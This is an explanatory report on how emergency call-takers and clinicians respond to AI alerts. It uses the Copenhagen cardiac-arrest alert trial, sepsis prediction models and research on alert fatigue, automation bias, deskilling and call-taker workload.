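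The same rule requires much more certainty for alerts that lower the response. For a nurse-line prompt, p is the probability that the caller can safely do without an ambulance, B is the value of the saved journey, and C is the harm to a seriously ill caller who does not get an ambulance. If that harm is 99 times the value of the journey, the call-taker should follow the prompt only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right.

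Ignoring an alert can therefore be reasonable even if the alert later proves correct. If the dispatcher can hear the patient talking, p is close to zero whatever the software's average accuracy. If the caller has just described slow, snoring breaths, p is well above 17.8%, and ignoring the alert is probably a mistake. The 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite a visible alert could include both reasonable and mistaken decisions.

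### How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

In a laboratory study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) presented people with alarms and varied how likely the alarms were to be true. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to that likelihood, which is called probability matching. Someone who expects 60% of alarms to be true, for example, responds to about 60% of them. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

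Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. To that person, every alarm has the same chance of being true, so if one is worth answering, they all are. Copenhagen dispatchers who matched would act on 17.8% of the alerts, the share that were correct, but would choose them more or less at random. Over the whole trial period, they would ignore about 776 of the 944 correct alerts and act on about 777 false ones. Real dispatchers can do better because they also hear the caller.

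Repeated false alarms can also weaken people's responses to alerts, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites experiments in which people who had experienced many false alarms trusted the system less, reacted more slowly and responded less often. Alerts that appear early in a call may be especially likely to be false, because the caller has said little and the software has less evidence to work with.

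Joachim Meyer, a human factors researcher, and the psychologists Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens distinguish between compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. In this account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed events mainly reduce reliance. The Copenhagen software produced about 26 false alerts for every cardiac arrest it missed, so dispatchers had much more reason to doubt its alerts than its silence.

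The cry-wolf effect does not appear in every experiment. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes two experiments in which participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes. In the first, the warnings sometimes missed a hazard but never gave a false alarm. In the second, the warnings also gave false alarms, and participants ignored them whether their reliability was high or low. This supports the idea that false alarms reduce compliance, but not Bliss and colleagues' finding that people's responses closely match an alarm's reliability.

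Other driving studies cited in the same work found similar compliance despite different false alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something. These studies used simulated tasks, and the participants were not professionals responsible for a patient. The results make it plausible that false alerts discouraged the Copenhagen dispatchers, but they cannot show by how much.

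### Ignored drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals and clinics provide much more evidence on ignored alerts than emergency calls do, because hospital computers have shown clinicians alerts for decades. The best-studied type warns that a new prescription may interact with another drug the patient is taking. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

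Clinicians can override many alerts and still usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of them. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They considered 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, even though the practices had already tried to remove unimportant warnings. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

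*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of interaction-alert overrides experts considered appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Experts assessing the same overrides usually agreed, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the criteria for judging overrides.

There is also little evidence that following more of these alerts would make patients healthier. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing, but they did not significantly reduce either the interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34) or deaths. The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile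 benefit. But if the benefit of acting on a typical interaction alert is small, the cost rule would support ignoring most of these alerts.

This defence of overriding assumes that clinicians read each alert before dismissing it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook the few alerts that could prevent harm. An emergency call-taker who dismissed every alert unread would also be right most of the time, and the override rate alone would not show that the alerts went unread.

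### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a closer comparison with cardiac arrest because it is uncommon, often fatal, and more treatable if staff notice it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

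Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the encounters. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the revised model developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. This was a clear improvement, but most of the revised model's alerts were still false.

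The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could simply have copied the other's setting. The share of alerts that were correct also depended on more than how common sepsis was. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common as in Michigan, yet a larger share of alerts was correct (20% compared with 13%) because the model's specificity was much higher there.

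These figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the same model was right for 14.5% of flagged patients but only about 4% of individual predictions, which means about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false. The Copenhagen trial counted each flagged call once, so its 17.8% is comparable to the per-patient figures.

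Clinicians paid much more attention to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At one hospital, the developers had responded to staff feedback by making the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which may have made the alerts more credible.

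The 38% measures how often clinicians agreed with an alert, and the alert itself may have influenced them. It implies about 10,700 confirmations, more than the 9,805 encounters the researchers later identified as sepsis. Some patients may have had several alerts, or clinicians may have confirmed cases that did not meet the researchers' criteria. The clinicians also had much longer to decide than a call-taker does. They evaluated only 53% of the alerts within an hour, whereas a cardiac arrest call in Copenhagen lasted about seven minutes.

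Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, found that use of the system was associated with a median time to the first antibiotic order that was 1.85 hours shorter. This does not prove that the alerts sped up treatment, because clinicians who respond quickly to alerts may treat patients quickly in general, and obvious sepsis makes it easier both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics. Henry, her colleague Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins have a financial interest in the system through the company Bayesian Health.

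Clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct TREWS alerts if the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual. A clinician might well miss these patients without help, so such alerts are potentially among the most useful. Similarly, in emergency calls, an alert can add most when it contradicts the call-taker, which is also when the call-taker has most reason to doubt it.

Sepsis alerts may help patients even though most are false. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower in hospitals that used alerts, although other improvements in care could explain part of the difference. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand that provides stronger evidence that alerts speed up treatment. With alerts, 68% of sepsis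 patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### Problems with "alert fatigue" as an explanation

Researchers often attribute ignored alerts to alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* gives the usual explanation, which is that many alerts shift clinicians from careful analysis to quick, habitual judgement. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared them at a single point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts caused the difference.

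Few researchers measure alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined the term in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Without that information, readers cannot tell a tired clinician from one who correctly rejects bad advice.

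Ray and colleagues also describe a study whose results fit poorly with fatigue. Override rates varied considerably between types of alert, whereas clinicians who had simply stopped paying attention should have overridden every type at a similar rate. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though not the highest override rate overall. Clinicians may have underestimated these warnings, or the alerts may have been badly designed. In that case, showing the severity of the interaction more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could also remove important ones.

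Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about checking a patient's home medications that appeared if doctors started the check before pharmacists had finished their part. Another alert was meant for hospital admissions but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. People may override such alerts because they come at the wrong time or are irrelevant to their work, rather than because they are tired of alerts.

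To separate fatigue from these other causes, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained decline in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. They have not yet tested this measure, but it would at least not count people as fatigued when they learn to reject more false alerts and still act on the correct ones.

The number of alerts probably does not explain what happened in Copenhagen. The researchers assigned 2,581 alerts to be shown over 16 months, about five a day across the whole centre. That is one for every 65 calls the software processed, and only about one call in 370 had a visible alert that was correct. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts because most were false, or they may have seen too few correct ones to learn when to trust them. The published results do not show whether dispatchers became less responsive over time.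 Blomberg and colleagues recorded when each alert appeared and whether the dispatcher heeded it, so their data might make it possible to test this.

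## When people follow a wrong alert or trust its silence

People who work with machine advice sometimes ignore it, but they also follow wrong alerts or miss problems because no alert appeared. Psychologists began to study these errors in simulated cockpits in the 1990s and attribute many of them to automation bias. Almost none of this research covers emergency calls, so its relevance to them depends on how closely a call-taker's task resembles a pilot's or a radiologist's.

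### How an alert can steer a decision

In a call, automation bias would probably begin with timing, because the alert appears while the call-taker is still forming an opinion. In Copenhagen, it appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognized the arrest themselves. The words "Suspect cardiac arrest" give the call-taker a hypothesis, and the next questions are likely to be about it. If the caller says that the patient is breathing "a bit heavily", a call-taker who already has an arrest in mind may take this for gasping. Questions that could rule out an arrest, such as whether the patient can squeeze the caller's hand, seem less urgent, and the call-taker grows more certain with little new information.

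The absence of an alert affects call-takers more gradually. After months in which the software has flagged most cardiac arrests, a call-taker may come to expect a message whenever something is seriously wrong. The call-taker then takes a blank screen as confirmation that the patient is in no danger, and listens less closely for signs of an arrest.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate studies in other settings. Eye tracking supports the idea that people search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. In a simulation by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots describing their decisions afterwards tended to recall cues that they had expected but that had never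 appeared.

### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes the experiment that became the standard demonstration of both errors. She published it with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students did a computer task that imitated parts of flying. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

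Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Those without it missed an average of only 0.18 (3%), so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

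The aid still helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. These averages imply that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost about 6 on the other 12. That is a gain of 0.127 for each event it got right and a loss of 0.516 for each one it got wrong. If q is the share of events on which the aid fails, it improves performance on average as long as

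(1 − q) × 0.127 > q × 0.516

which is true if q is below about 20%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a less reliable aid in the same way, whereas they would probably check it more often.

The students' aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, so they had far more reason to follow it than Copenhagen dispatchers had to follow their alerts. But the absence of an alert in Copenhagen was even more reliable than the students' aid. It was correct about 999 times in 1,000, since only about 166 of the roughly 163,700 unflagged calls concerned an arrest. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) cites several studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less carefully than unreliable ones. Omission errors may therefore have been a greater danger in Copenhagen than commission errors.

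Professional pilots make these errors too. Goddard reports that the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulation made omission errors 55% of the time. Goddard puts their rate of commission errors at zero, but a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives 100% for what appears to be the same research.

### Competing explanations

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people rely too much on machines. The table below sets out what each would predict.

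| Explanation | Why the person makes the error | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Checking takes work, and the machine offers an answer without it | Errors become rarer when checking is quick and easy |
| Misplaced trust | The person sees contrary evidence but gives the machine more weight | Errors persist when all the evidence is in plain view |
| Attention drawn away | Another task, or the alert itself, takes attention away from the contrary evidence | Errors increase with the number of tasks, even among people who intend to check |
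| Diffused responsibility | The person feels that the machine, or a colleague, is in charge of noticing problems | Errors become rarer when people feel personally answerable |

Skitka tested whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The students learned how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source, and they chose the computer about as often as the gauges. The average choice was 0.01, on a scale where +1 meant the computer and −1 meant the gauges. In a version about an overheating car, with 69 other students, the average was −0.01.

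Skitka concludes that people made commission errors in the cockpit task because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they checked them and trusted the aid more. The conclusion is reasonable, but a written scenario removes most of what makes checking difficult. The students had no other tasks, and the scenario stated the reliability of each source as a percentage. The averages also hid a split between students who tended to favour the computer and those who tended to favour the gauges.

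Overrating the aid cannot explain the errors in the main experiment either. Participants underestimated how often it gave correct instructions, putting the figure at about 82%, and they all remembered that the gauges were never wrong. Trust still played some part, since participants who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although the summary in Skitka's report states the reverse.

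Some evidence supports diffused responsibility. Participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. However, they were asked about this after the task, and people who had relied on the aid might describe it that way in hindsight. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Telling pilots they would be held accountable had no significant effect, though Goddard cites two other studies in which such pressure helped.

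In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in how many events they missed. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31%. Two people watching independently, each with a 31% chance of missing an event, would both miss it only about 10% of the time. Each partner may have relied on the other, but the second member of each pair was also solving multiplication problems, so distraction could explain the result equally well.

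The same experiment tested three ways of getting people to check the aid. Requiring participants to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages. Explaining omission and commission errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the EU's AI Act expects providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Such awareness may therefore do little for people who trust the system when it gives no alert.

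In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias and complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of a machine, as overlapping problems that arise when people direct their attention elsewhere. The eye-tracking results fit this account, but they also fit the view that radiologists were saving effort, because both explanations predict that radiologists would look less. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to make checking easier without changing the number of tasks, and then change the number of tasks without making checking easier or harder.

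Many people fail to check the automation, which is important for emergency calls because checking takes more time and effort there than it did in the laboratory. A pilot can check a gauge with a glance, but a call-taker has to ask another question, wait for a frightened caller to answer, and decide what the answer means. The evidence against an alert may not exist until the call-taker asks for it.

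### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The best-known medical review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), covers 74 studies selected from 13,821 search results. The thesis version of the review combines four of these studies in a meta-analysis. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and one concerned nurses checking orders for drug infusions. Clinicians made the error being studied in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with faulty computer support and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

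Wrong advice therefore increased errors by about a quarter, but clinicians often made the same mistake without it. Counting every wrong decision that matches a machine's wrong advice would greatly exaggerate automation bias. Other studies avoid this problem by recording each clinician's answer before and after the advice. Goddard describes four in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers changed from correct to wrong.

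Automation bias also affects treatment. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots.

Studies of newer AI have found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong,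 compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they combine the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the study measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in clinical use.

In a randomized study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI affected diagnoses by 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were correct 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

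The same arithmetic as for the cockpit aid gives a similar limit. A mix of predictions from the biased and standard models would improve clinicians' accuracy only if less than 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of the predictions came from the biased model.

### Wrong advice from language models

The 2023 studies used AI models that are now old, but they mainly tested how people respond to advice, and better software does not necessarily change that. More accurate advice gives people fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but also less practice in rejecting them and more reason to stop checking.

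Research has since turned to large language models, which can produce fluent arguments for a diagnosis. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians using such a model showed significant automation bias, even when its advice was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced participants' accuracy significantly below their unaided level. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to the odds rather than the probability.

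*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized simulation that comes closer to an emergency call, because physicians received suggestions from a voice-based tool while they were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. The paper reports a sign of over-reliance. Unlike a call-taker, a physician in a consultation can see and examine the patient.

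Over-reliance is not inevitable in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But the trial did not deliberately give physicians wrong advice, and notes that look alike on average could still include a few cases in which a physician copied a serious mistake.

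### Whether experience protects

Dratsch and colleagues' results partly support the claim that experience protects against automation bias. The most experienced radiologists lost much less accuracy than the others when a suggestion was wrong, but they still rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion | Difference in percentage points |
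|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Moderate experience made little difference. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a service that checked accuracy only while its software was working well would not have noticed which group was most at risk.

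Experience with a task and experience with a particular system can have opposite effects. In several of the studies that Goddard reviews, people with more experience of the task were better at recognizing bad advice. Inexperienced users followed it more often, although they also tended to gain most from the system overall. But in one study, people who had become familiar with a system monitored it less well. In another study, physicians were more likely to accept a computer's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.

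Clinical experience may therefore help call-takers reject false alerts, but probably less in calls about cardiac arrest. Arrests are so rare that even an experienced call-taker has handled far fewer of them than a senior radiologist has read mammograms. Call-takers also often don't learn what happened to the patient, which makes it harder for them to discover when the software tends to be wrong.

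### Whether explanations help

In theory, an explanation should let people see when a machine reached its conclusion for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by showing some participants which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With these explanations, the biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points instead of 11.3. The difference of 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded) had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped a little or not at all.

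Some of the errors should have been easy to spot. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have understood the highlighting, or may have taken it as evidence that the software had examined the image carefully.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. However, Goddard cites an earlier experiment in which people relied on an aid more appropriately once they knew how it reasoned. Knowing a system's general weaknesses may be more useful than a picture or sentence justifying one recommendation, but these studies do not compare the two directly. *The effect of medical explanations from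 large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that most language model research with physicians has focused on whether the diagnosis was correct and neglected the effect of the accompanying explanation.

The Copenhagen trial cannot settle the question because none of its alerts came with an explanation. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a proposal to add explanations to increase trust and compliance, but stresses that no study has investigated why dispatchers did not comply.

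Greater compliance would also be a poor measure of success, because most of the alerts are false. A useful explanation would increase compliance with correct alerts and reduce it with false ones. For example, the explanation might be that the caller described "snoring" breaths. The dispatcher could then recall whether the caller had said this and ask about the breathing again. A list of words with numerical weights would be much harder to check during a call.

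An explanation can also misrepresent the model, because many methods use a second, simpler model to approximate what a complex one did. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes such a method in brain imaging and warns that its explanations may not accurately show how the original models worked.

### Loss of skill after long use

Automation bias affects decisions people make with a machine's help. Using the machine for a long time may also make them worse at deciding without it, because they get less practice in searching for evidence themselves. A European Parliament opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote raised this concern before the AI Act became law.

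Some of the clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it to help doctors find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

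In this observational study, the researchers did not randomize which examinations used AI, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload in the second period could account for some of the decline. The study also covered only a few months on either side of the change, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill or lost more of it.

Cardiac arrest alerts probably pose less risk of dispatchers losing practice. In Copenhagen, dispatchers handled dozens of calls for every alert they saw, and they still had to ask about consciousness and breathing in every call. They would lose more practice if software chose the questions or made the first assessment of the caller. That loss would be most dangerous during an outage, when a call-taker has to work without the software after months of its help.

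### A false alert and a missed arrest

None of the studies of emergency calls described so far measured how often a live alert system leads call-takers to make either error. Two invented calls show how these errors could happen and how much weight call-takers should give to an alert or its absence.

In the first call, a woman says her husband has collapsed in the kitchen and is not answering. He has in fact fainted. The call-taker thinks a faint is likely and puts the chance of a cardiac arrest at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, before an alert appears. In Copenhagen, an alert multiplied the odds by about 33, which would raise the chance here to about 63%. The true figure would be lower, because the alert is based on the same words the call-taker has already taken into account. Even so, the call-taker is right to take the alert seriously and may well start CPR instructions.

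As the woman begins chest compressions, she says that her husband is pushing her hands away. The call-taker should then stop the compressions and ask whether he can speak. But the alert may lead the call-taker to assume that the movement is a seizure, which can accompany a cardiac arrest, and tell her to carry on. The man then receives painful compressions he does not need, while an ambulance and a physician rush to him.

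The first decision was reasonable and the second was a commission error. The Copenhagen records might show whether alerts make such errors more common. Blomberg and colleagues randomized the calls with false alerts before leaving them out of their main comparison. They could therefore compare how often dispatchers sent the full response, or started CPR instructions, when the alert was visible and when it was hidden.

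In the second call, a man says his mother is slumped in her chair and will not wake up, but that she is breathing. When the call-taker asks how she is breathing, he says she is snoring. She is in cardiac arrest. He has a strong accent, the speech recognition mistranscribes "snoring", and no alert appears. The call-taker had put the chance of an arrest at 30% but now reasons that the software would have flagged one. The call-taker decides that the mother is in a deep sleep after taking medication, and does not ask the man to describe each breath.

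The software misses about 15% of arrests and stays silent in 97.4% of other calls, so its silence multiplies the odds of an arrest by 0.15/0.974, or about 0.15. That would reduce the chance from 30% to about 6%, still easily enough to justify another question about her breathing. The reduction should be smaller in a call like this one, because many of the arrests the software misses involve callers who describe normal breathing or have trouble making themselves understood.

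The blank screen could also mean that the software is down, as it was for about a quarter of calls during the Copenhagen trial. If outages are still that common and the screen gives no sign of them, a blank screen multiplies the odds of cardiac arrest by only (0.253 + 0.747 × 0.15)/(0.253 + 0.747 × 0.974), or about 0.37. The chance that the mother is in cardiac arrest is then about 14%.

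## Time pressure and workload

In the second invented call, one more question about the mother's breathing might have revealed the cardiac arrest. The question takes only a few seconds, but the call-taker has to ask it while also listening, typing and calming the caller. Time pressure can therefore lead a call-taker to trust the absence of an alert, follow a wrong alert or dismiss a correct one.

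### What call-takers do during a call

*Burnout and Perceived Stress of Polish Emergency Call Takers and Dispatchers* describes the work in Poland's 17 emergency centres, where call-takers work 12-hour shifts. They find out what has happened, where, and how many people are hurt, enter the report into a computer system, and pass it to the ambulance, fire or police service. While typing, they have to keep a distressed caller answering questions and follow a protocol, often with the map, the call record and the questions on separate screens.

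Call-takers follow long protocols. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe a training system they built with the emergency centre in Nashville, Tennessee. To check trainees' calls automatically, they translated the centre's protocols into 1,651 requirements. Only some apply to any one call, but the call-taker has to remember which ones.

An alert competes with the dispatcher's other tasks for attention. In Copenhagen, alerts appeared a little over 80 seconds into the call on average, when many dispatchers were still trying to find out whether the patient was breathing. Reading "Suspect cardiac arrest" takes about a second, so most of the extra work is deciding how to respond.

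### Call volume, staffing and burnout

American centres answered 211.1 million emergency calls in 2019, according to Federal Communications Commission (FCC) figures reported by RCR Wireless News. That is roughly 110 calls a day for each of the more than 5,300 centres, but volumes vary widely. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Calendar Year 2025 911 Call Volume* lists 493,622 calls to the Boston police, about 1,350 a day, and 710 to the centre in Carlisle, about two a day. Call-takers in Boston have less time between calls, and those in Carlisle get very little practice with rare emergencies.

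Many centres also lack staff. Chen and Ma cite shortages of more than 25% in many American centres and close to 40% in some. In the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *IAED NASNA Staffing Survey Report 2023* (2023), some centres were fully staffed and others had more than 70% of their posts vacant. Many states link staffing problems to a lack of money, according to the FCC's *16th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2024).

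New recruits do not relieve their colleagues quickly. Each may need up to 720 hours of individual instruction, which takes an experienced call-taker off the phones. The Los Angeles Police Department (2026) estimates that a new call-taker needs about a year to qualify fully, and it had 73 people in training in October 2025.

Figures on burnout are less precise. *Burnout in Out-of-Hospital Emergency Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis based on a literature search in July 2026, estimates that 33% of these workers have high emotional exhaustion (95% confidence interval 22% to 45%). This covers out-of-hospital emergency care in general, so it may not hold for call-takers. In *Evaluation of call volume and negative emotions in emergency response system telecommunicators*, Hoang, Hillier and colleagues (2022) cite American research in which 18% of call-takers screened positive for post-traumatic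 stress disorder and 15% for major depression, compared with 5% and 8% of the general population.

The most widely reported recent figures come from the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 survey, which the vendor Carbyne ran with NENA. Nearly 70% of the call-takers surveyed felt stress before every shift, according to Police1. Carbyne's *Third Annual Pulse of 9-1-1 Report Finds Burnout, Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the share of centres with open positions fell from 82% to 74% in a year, while burnout became the main workforce concern. Carbyne benefits if centres see burnout as a problem that technology can solve.

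### How researchers measure workload

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s. According to *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. In the weighted version, people also indicate how much each factor contributed to their workload.

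The raw average can hide the kind of load that matters in a call. Suppose a call-taker rates mental demand at 80 out of 100, physical demand at 10, time demand at 90, the performance item at 40, effort at 80 and frustration at 60. The score is 60, which looks moderate because the low rating for physical demand offsets the high rating for time demand.

Another limitation is that people complete the questionnaire after the task, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out. One rating for a seven-minute call cannot show how busy the call-taker was in the 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and a call that ended badly may seem more demanding in hindsight. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated users to forecast the scores before anyone attempts a task. This might help developers compare screen designs, but it is not meant to replace studies with real users.

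Researchers can also give people a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slower responses suggest that the main task leaves less attention to spare. This method tracks changes from moment to moment, but it adds work, so it suits simulated calls but is hard to justify in real ones.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate and pupil size, do not interrupt the call-taker. However, a parent screaming on the line can raise a call-taker's heart rate even if the decision is easy, and pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen.

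Emergency centres usually track how quickly they answer calls. According to King County's *911 Call Statistics*, call-takers in the Seattle area answered about 95% to 98% of 911 calls within 15 to 20 seconds between October 2025 and September 2026. Such figures show whether callers have to wait, but not how much a call-taker has to do during a call.

### What it costs to check an alert

Checking a cardiac arrest alert usually means asking the caller another question. The call-taker might ask the caller to watch the patient's chest and report each breath. This takes longer than asking whether the patient is breathing, but it reduces the risk of mistaking gasping for normal breathing. An overloaded call-taker can save this time by following the alert without checking it or by dismissing it without reading it.

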